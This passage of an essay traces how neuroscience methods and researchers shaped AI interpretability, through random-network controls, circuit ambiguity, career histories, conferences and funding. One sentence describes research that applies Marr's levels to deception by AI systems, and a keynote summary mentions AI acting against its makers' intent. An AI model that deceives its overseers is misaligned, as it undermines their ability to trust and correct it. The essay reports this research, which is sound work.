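If none of 20 copies matches the real network, $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048. The copies don't need training, so the test takes fairly little compute even for large models.

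They applied the test to Google's BERT, comparing it with 100 copies that had random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. A random network still preserves information about which words are in its input, and words like "awful" are enough to classify many reviews. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

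In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The model's representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than random ones, so the model computes something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

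This control would not have caught the misleading result in Jonas and Kording. A randomly wired chip would run no games, so the finding about the 186 transistors would easily have passed the comparison. Comparing against random networks can show that a finding doesn't require a mechanism, but not that a description of a real mechanism is wrong.

Méloux and colleagues recognise this, and consider it a deeper problem that several explanations can be equally good. Their smallest example has two units, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either unit is. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so a circuit containing only A and one containing only B both look perfect. But if the researcher switches A on while the input is off, the output comes on, which the circuit containing only B cannot explain. Doing the same with B rules out the circuit containing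 only A, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

A wider range of interventions settled that case, and better statistics alone would not have. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which interventions' effects an explanation should predict, report how much the explanation varies with the data and settings, and list every explanation that remains when the evidence supports more than one. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

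### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt a logic of inference that neuroscientists developed over decades. A researcher who finds a selective unit should test whether the computation depends on that unit alone or on a pattern across many. If a probe can read some information, the researcher should find out whether later stages use it. If ablating a component has an effect, the researcher should propose what operation the component performs and predict which other quantities should change and which should not. The researcher then has to work out how the components depend on one another and whether the account holds in other networks and conditions. The way the researcher measures things affects all of these answers.

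The last check partly addresses the problem of too many circuits. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. If that is common, researchers may get stable explanations by describing algorithms instead of seeking a definitive list of components.

David Marr's three levels of analysis lead to similar advice. Zhonghao He and colleagues apply them to deception by AI systems. At the top level, a researcher has to define what counts as lying for a model and when it happens. The middle level concerns how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. The question of which units or attention operations are involved comes only at the bottom level. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive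 Neuroscience* (2024), by Martina Vilas and colleagues, also recommends working at several levels, so that findings at one level limit the possible explanations at the others.

Marr's levels show what went wrong with the Donkey Kong transistors. "Running Donkey Kong" poorly describes what any part of the chip does, and more precision at the implementation level cannot fix that. But the levels do not select an explanation by themselves. Everybody knew exactly what the exclusive-or network computed, and two algorithms still fitted.

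Interpretability researchers have the means to keep testing, which neuroscientists lack. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers can intervene on a network in any way they like and build the comparison systems they need. They can randomise the weights and keep the architecture, train the same design again from another starting point, or plant a known circuit and see whether a method finds it. They can also repeat an ablation from exactly the same state, which no experimenter can do with an animal. Jonas and Kording had nearly as much control over their chip, so access alone is not enough. Researchers also need to use it to run experiments that could prove a particular explanation wrong.

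When an explanation of neural data fails, a neuroscientist can blame signals from an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's alertness. Lindsay notes that nobody can make these excuses for an artificial network. If every activation has been recorded and the explanation still fails, the fault lies with the explanation or the method that produced it.

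## Which people and institutions carried the ideas?

Students learn rules of inference like those Hu and colleagues recommend mostly by working in a laboratory, so such rules probably spread best when people change fields. Citations are an easier way to measure the exchange of ideas, but they miss much of what people bring from their old fields.

### What citation counts show

In a citation analysis in The Transmitter, Renato Duarte found that neuroscience mostly took tools from AI, while AI mostly took classical concepts from neuroscience. Duarte describes the connection as real and gaining momentum, but narrow, and thinks the machinery of recent AI owes neuroscience "surprisingly little".

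Two commentaries, listed in The Transmitter's *Machine learning* section, dispute how to interpret the result. Kim Stachenfeld, a neuroscientist at Google DeepMind, argues that the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience shows substantial influence. The disagreement is partly about whether to count these papers or measure their share of all AI papers. If 100 of 1,000 AI papers drew on neuroscience in one year and 1,000 of 50,000 did so later (invented figures), the number rose tenfold while the share fell from 10% to 2%. The number is more useful for judging whether neuroscience still supplies ideas, and the share for judging whether AI depends on them.

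Stachenfeld's commentary also points to design choices in current AI that parallel supposed properties of the brain, though a parallel is weaker evidence of influence than a citation. Kunihiko Fukushima based a 1980 forerunner of the convolutional network directly on Hubel and Wiesel's description of visual cortex. But attention entered language processing in 2014 as a way to align words in machine translation, and it shares little with attention in the brain except the name.

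The other commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. This seems right, because a researcher who learned in a neuroscience laboratory to test a cell's supposed function by silencing it may do the same to a unit in an artificial network without citing anyone. But tracing careers can easily overestimate the influence, since almost any idea a former neuroscientist has can be credited to neuroscience afterwards.

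Citations can also overstate neuroscience's influence on AI. The top two papers in The Transmitter's *What are the most cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years* are about an AI program that plays Go. If a database classifies those papers as neuroscience, every AI paper that cites them appears to draw on brain research.

Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, studied the spread of AI into neuroscience using 855,691 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020. About 3% of the papers (26,374) had AI-related keywords in the title or abstract. A language model converted each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, and a second program reduced these to a position on a two-dimensional map, where the papers formed nine clusters.

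Fontaine then asked whether AI had become part of each cluster's ordinary vocabulary. For each cluster, the study linked any two concepts that appeared in the same paper, and scored how central each AI concept was:

$\tilde{c} = \dfrac{c}{c_{max}}$

Here $c$ is the largest number for which the concept belongs to a group whose members each have at least $c$ links to other members, and $c_{max}$ is the highest value of $c$ in the network. If $c_{max}$ is 40, an AI concept with a $c$ of 30 scores 0.75.

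AI and neuroscience kept growing together, especially in research on neurodegenerative disease since the 1990s. But the citations showed that AI tools developed in one part of neuroscience mostly stayed there. In an earlier study of collaboration, Fontaine and colleagues likewise found that AI in neuroscience was mainly the work of a specialised group.

These results provide little evidence about interpretability. The dataset counts a program that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans as AI. It could not include the CKA paper, which appeared at a conference, because Fontaine used only journals. The data also stop in 2020, before most work on language models. The results do suggest that tools don't spread through neuroscience on their own merits, even between neighbouring specialties.

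### From neuroscience laboratories to DeepMind and Google

DeepMind had neuroscientists from the beginning. Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from University College London and studied memory and imagination in people with damage to the hippocampus. The company later hired Matthew Botvinick from Princeton to lead its neuroscience research.

David Barrett and Ari Morcos brought ablation from neuroscience to DeepMind. In 2016, Barrett had published a theory with Sophie Denève and Christian Machens of how a network of neurons can compensate when some of them die. Morcos had recorded neural activity in the parietal cortex of mice in a virtual maze for his doctorate at Harvard. By 2018, they were deleting units from image networks with Matthew Botvinick and Neil Rabinowitz, another former neuroscientist, to test whether selective units mattered to the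 networks' performance.

Barrett and Morcos then wrote their review with Jakob Macke, a computational neuroscientist in Munich. The review, an early attempt to compare the two fields' methods, covers tuning curves, ablation, reducing activity to a few dimensions, and comparing representations. It considers what each field could take from the other and proposes using artificial networks as model systems for neuroscience.

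David Sussillo trained in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia and worked at Stanford with Krishna Shenoy, whose group recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys. At Google Brain, then a separate laboratory within Google, he continued to search trained networks for fixed points and extended the search to networks that processed written reviews. He later moved to Meta Reality Labs while keeping a post at Stanford. Sussillo had helped invent this method in theoretical neuroscience, and it reached language processing largely because he took a job at Google.

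Simon Kornblith's background in neuroscience probably explains why CKA drew on RSA when SVCCA had not. Before joining Google Brain, he recorded neural activity in monkeys in Earl Miller's laboratory at MIT, one of the groups behind the 2013 work on mixed selectivity.

The SVCCA team also had a connection to neuroscience through Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had done a doctorate at Berkeley's Redwood Center, where Bruno Olshausen works. The neuroscience precedent cited in the SVCCA paper was by Sussillo, who worked at the same company. The evidence is only circumstantial, but the team seems to have known its colleagues' neuroscience work better than the neuroscience in the journals.

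Chris Olah came to interpretability from programming and visualisation rather than neuroscience. Olah worked at Google Brain and then OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic in 2021, and took the search for features and circuits in image networks from one company to the next.

### MIT and the laboratories it supplied

At MIT, ideas passed between neighbouring laboratories. James DiCarlo, Nancy Kanwisher and Evelina Fedorenko all belong to the McGovern Institute for Brain Research. Fedorenko had been a postdoctoral researcher with Kanwisher, who studied face perception by locating the relevant brain region in each person before testing it. Fedorenko applied the same strategy to language. Josh McDermott, who co-authored the 1997 paper on the fusiform face area, now runs an MIT laboratory and was a senior author on the model metamers work.

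Daniel Yamins, a mathematician by training, learned neuroscience in DiCarlo's laboratory, then started a group at Stanford and worked there with Kalanit Grill-Spector, an expert on the human visual cortex, on networks whose units are arranged on a sheet. Martin Schrimpf took Brain-Score from DiCarlo's laboratory to EPFL in Switzerland. Schrimpf had also worked with Fedorenko, and the EPFL group later applied Fedorenko's localizer to language models and built TopoLM.

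In these cases, people who knew how neuroscientists use the localizer and the encoding model brought them to AI interpretability. They still made mistakes, because people can know how a method works on brains without knowing which of its assumptions will fail in language models. The localizers for arithmetic and social reasoning worked poorly there, although some of the researchers had been trained by the people who used localizers on brains.

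### Neuroscientists at Anthropic

Several members of Anthropic's interpretability team began in neuroscience. Jack Lindsey, a leading author of its 2025 work on circuits in Claude, did a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia. Earlier, at Stanford, Lindsey helped to show that an image network develops retina-like units if its early layers have to pass everything through a narrow channel, as the eye does through the optic nerve. Nicholas Sofroniew, who led the study of emotion patterns in Claude, had worked on touch in mice and on microscopes that record from large areas of cortex.

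Trenton Bricken is the most direct link between interpretability and the older theory of sparse coding. Bricken was a doctoral student with Gabriel Kreiman, one of the creators of PredNet, and in 2023 published a paper on sparse representations with Olshausen, who had used sparse coding to explain V1. In the same year, Bricken led Anthropic's first large study using sparse autoencoders. Bricken could therefore discuss sparse coding directly with Olshausen, although interpretability researchers did not depend on this one contact.

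Such contacts did not guarantee that a team would know the relevant literature, as the absence of mixed selectivity from Anthropic's superposition paper shows.

### Places to meet

The two fields once shared a conference, NeurIPS, which began in 1987 for people interested in both biological and artificial neural networks and is now the largest meeting in machine learning. In Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel*, Alexandre Pouget said he belonged to a generation that "grew up" there and so met theoretical ideas early. As machine learning came to dominate NeurIPS, computational neuroscientists started their own meetings, including Cosyne, which Pouget, Anthony Zador and others founded in 2004.

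Nikolaus Kriegeskorte helped to found the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, which first met in New York in 2017. It was meant to bring together people who study the brain, study behaviour or build AI. It also runs "generative adversarial collaborations", in which researchers who disagree work out together what evidence would settle their dispute. This format suits debates like the one about encoding models, where both sides accept the scores but disagree about what they mean.

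The important publication for interpretability was Distill, an online journal that Olah and Shan Carter started in 2017. Its articles had interactive diagrams, so a reader could look through the images that activated a unit instead of relying on a few chosen examples. Distill published the work on curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and CLIP's Spider-Man unit. Its editors, who described themselves as burnt out, suspended the journal in 2021. Anthropic's team has since published its main papers on its own website.

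Publishing this way is quick, but neuroscientists who follow journals are less likely to see the results, and a citation study like Fontaine's omits them. Neuroscience journals, by contrast, can take years to publish a paper. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, the attendee's account of Cosyne 2026, mentions a paper on learning signals in cortical dendrites that appeared in February 2026, more than three years after it was apparently submitted. Sharkey's interim report on sparse autoencoders had just come out in December 2022. By the time the dendrite paper appeared, interpretability researchers had adopted the method, applied it to commercial models and begun to doubt it.

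The two literatures also use different terms for related ideas. Someone who searches for "polysemantic" will not find the papers on mixed selectivity, and a search for "ablation" misses much of what neuroscientists have learned from lesions. Chance, Aimone and colleagues argue in *Crossing the Cleft*, a 2020 paper on communication between the fields, that the difficulty goes deeper than vocabulary. AI researchers tend to borrow fairly abstract ideas about function, as in reinforcement learning, while neuroscientists are collecting ever more detailed data on how the brain is built. A neuroscientist may therefore have an answer that an AI researcher needs without either realizing that they are asking the same question.

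Since 2024, workshops on representational alignment at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, have brought together people who compare networks, brains and human judgements. The NeuroAI Workshop's *2nd International Workshop on Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro* (2026) announces a meeting in Montreal in February 2027, following the first in Singapore. The organisers promise shared benchmarks so that the two directions of research do not remain "separate literatures". One of the speakers, Blake Richards, studied cognitive science and AI at Toronto and neuroscience at Oxford, and now works at Google and McGill University.

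The same people now attend both neuroscience and AI meetings on measures of similarity, which should reduce accidental reinvention, at least in that area. Alex Williams, who had also helped to analyse Google's recurrent networks, taught a four-hour tutorial on comparing neural signals at Cosyne 2026. He told the students that no method is best for all cases.

### Olah's appeal at Cosyne

Olah gave the keynote at the same conference, in Lisbon, by video because Anthropic was having difficulties with the US Department of War, and asked the organisers not to post the recording. The account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* therefore relies on notes taken in a dark auditorium. Its author was among the conference's 1,366 attendees.

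Olah said at the start that AI had reached too precarious a point for a regular talk. The audience, Olah said, had "two to three years" to make a difference. Olah listed personal fears, including AI systems that don't act as their makers intended, new weapons, AI making governments more authoritarian, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration.

The technical part began with the objection that language models merely predict text. Olah replied that beyond some point a model cannot get better at prediction without some understanding of what the text is about. The attendee compares this to building a machine to stay in the air as long as possible, where better springs and parachutes help for a while but eventually the machine has to fly. Olah also answered critics who call progress through larger models engineering rather than science, saying that evolution tinkers too and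 that its tinkering produced brains.

Olah then described Anthropic's work on emotion patterns in Claude, and told the neuroscientists several times that they could help explain what AI companies were making. At the end, Olah showed a photograph of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had left Europe with his family shortly before World War II, and expressed a certain "kinship" with him.

The audience applauded a hostile question, and people posted memes in the conference chat, which someone at a dinner later said was in poor taste. One attendee found the claims about the next few years self-important. The attendee agreed that people need to understand language models, but still found a worm's intelligence more interesting than superhuman intelligence.

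A decade ago, according to the attendee, neuroscience was a reasonable choice both for people who wanted to study intelligence and for people who wanted to understand brains. Once artificial systems became very capable, many of the first group left for AI, where there was also far more money. Olah was therefore recruiting from people who had already had the chance to leave and had stayed. This selection effect makes the reception weaker evidence of whether neuroscientists' skills are useful for interpretability, or of how younger researchers would respond to the same appeal.

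### Money and computing

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of people with new doctorates in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies can offer high salaries, and they also have the computers and control access to the models whose weights they keep private. A neuroscientist who wants to work on the most capable models therefore has a scientific reason to join a company as well as a financial one.

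Universities lose more than they gain from this arrangement, although Sussillo and Richards show that people can hold positions at both a university and a company. Fontaine also describes a worry in the literature that AI research in companies has narrowed towards very large models with short-term uses and moved away from basic research on the brain.

Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main US government programme for new neuroscience tools, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024. Two of its staff, Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco, whom The Transmitter (2024) interviewed, organised a BRAIN workshop on NeuroAI, the usual name for research that combines neuroscience and AI. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, called the mood at this summer's BRAIN meeting "febrile". Neuroscientists had better tools and brain atlases than ever, partly thanks to AI, but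 their funding was fluctuating and AI was moving rapidly into scientific work.

Researchers have twice sought funding for a programme built on the exchange. In 2022 Zador, Richards and 25 others published a white paper calling for large investments in NeuroAI. They argued that much of AI still relies on neuroscience that is decades old, and that only a minority of researchers use newer findings. They wanted more people trained in both fields, and proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to match the behaviour of a real one, so that an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam.

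The white paper's signatories included DiCarlo, Olshausen, Sussillo, Botvinick and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Commenters on the forum post *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda* disagreed about how much this proved. One said that a view held by 27 people could still be losing popularity. Another replied that the signatories were major decision-makers at well-resourced laboratories who could take the field in that direction. The first comment has held up better, since LeCun has left Meta and the leading systems of 2026 came mostly from the large-scale training that the signatories had hoped to supplement.

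The white paper was about building better AI and had little to do with explaining it. The 2024 roadmap on neuroscience and AI safety, which Mineault led at the philanthropic Amaranth Foundation, deals more directly with interpretability. It evaluates several ways neuroscience might make AI safer, including training models on brain data, copying more of the brain's architecture, and using neuroscience methods to interpret models. Its authors came from universities, the Allen Institute and organisations such as E11 Bio, which develops ways to map the brain's wiring. As is usual with roadmaps, many of them would benefit if funders followed the advice. Interpretability is the cheapest of these proposals to try, because researchers can test a method on an existing model without collecting new brain data.

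### Does AI still need neuroscience?

Ankit Patel, who works in both neuroscience and engineering in Houston, said at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) that building powerful AI models no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments. But he urged neuroscientists to consider what their field could contribute. Companies have since improved their models mainly with more computing, more data and better training methods, which supports his claim about building models. They would have lost little by ignoring the last twenty years of brain research.

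Zador replies in an essay in The Transmitter that John von Neumann's 1945 design for a stored-program computer had a chapter on whether the machine was sufficiently like a brain, and cited only McCulloch and Pitts's paper on neurons. This history doesn't show that the next advance will also come from neuroscience.

A better rebuttal is that brains still do some things that AI systems do badly, such as learning continually from little experience on very little power. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with Sussillo, suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still inform AI in the long term. The long-term claim is too open-ended to refute easily or to help a funder much.

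Both sides of this argument are mostly talking about how to build AI. Engineers can train a better model without understanding the present one, so neuroscience could be of little use to a company's engineers and of real use to its interpretability team. That team has to work out what a system does when nobody designed its parts, a problem neuroscientists have faced for much longer. Anthropic's hiring of neuroscientists suggests that at least one company sees some value in their experience, though it may have wanted them mainly because they could also program and analyse large datasets.
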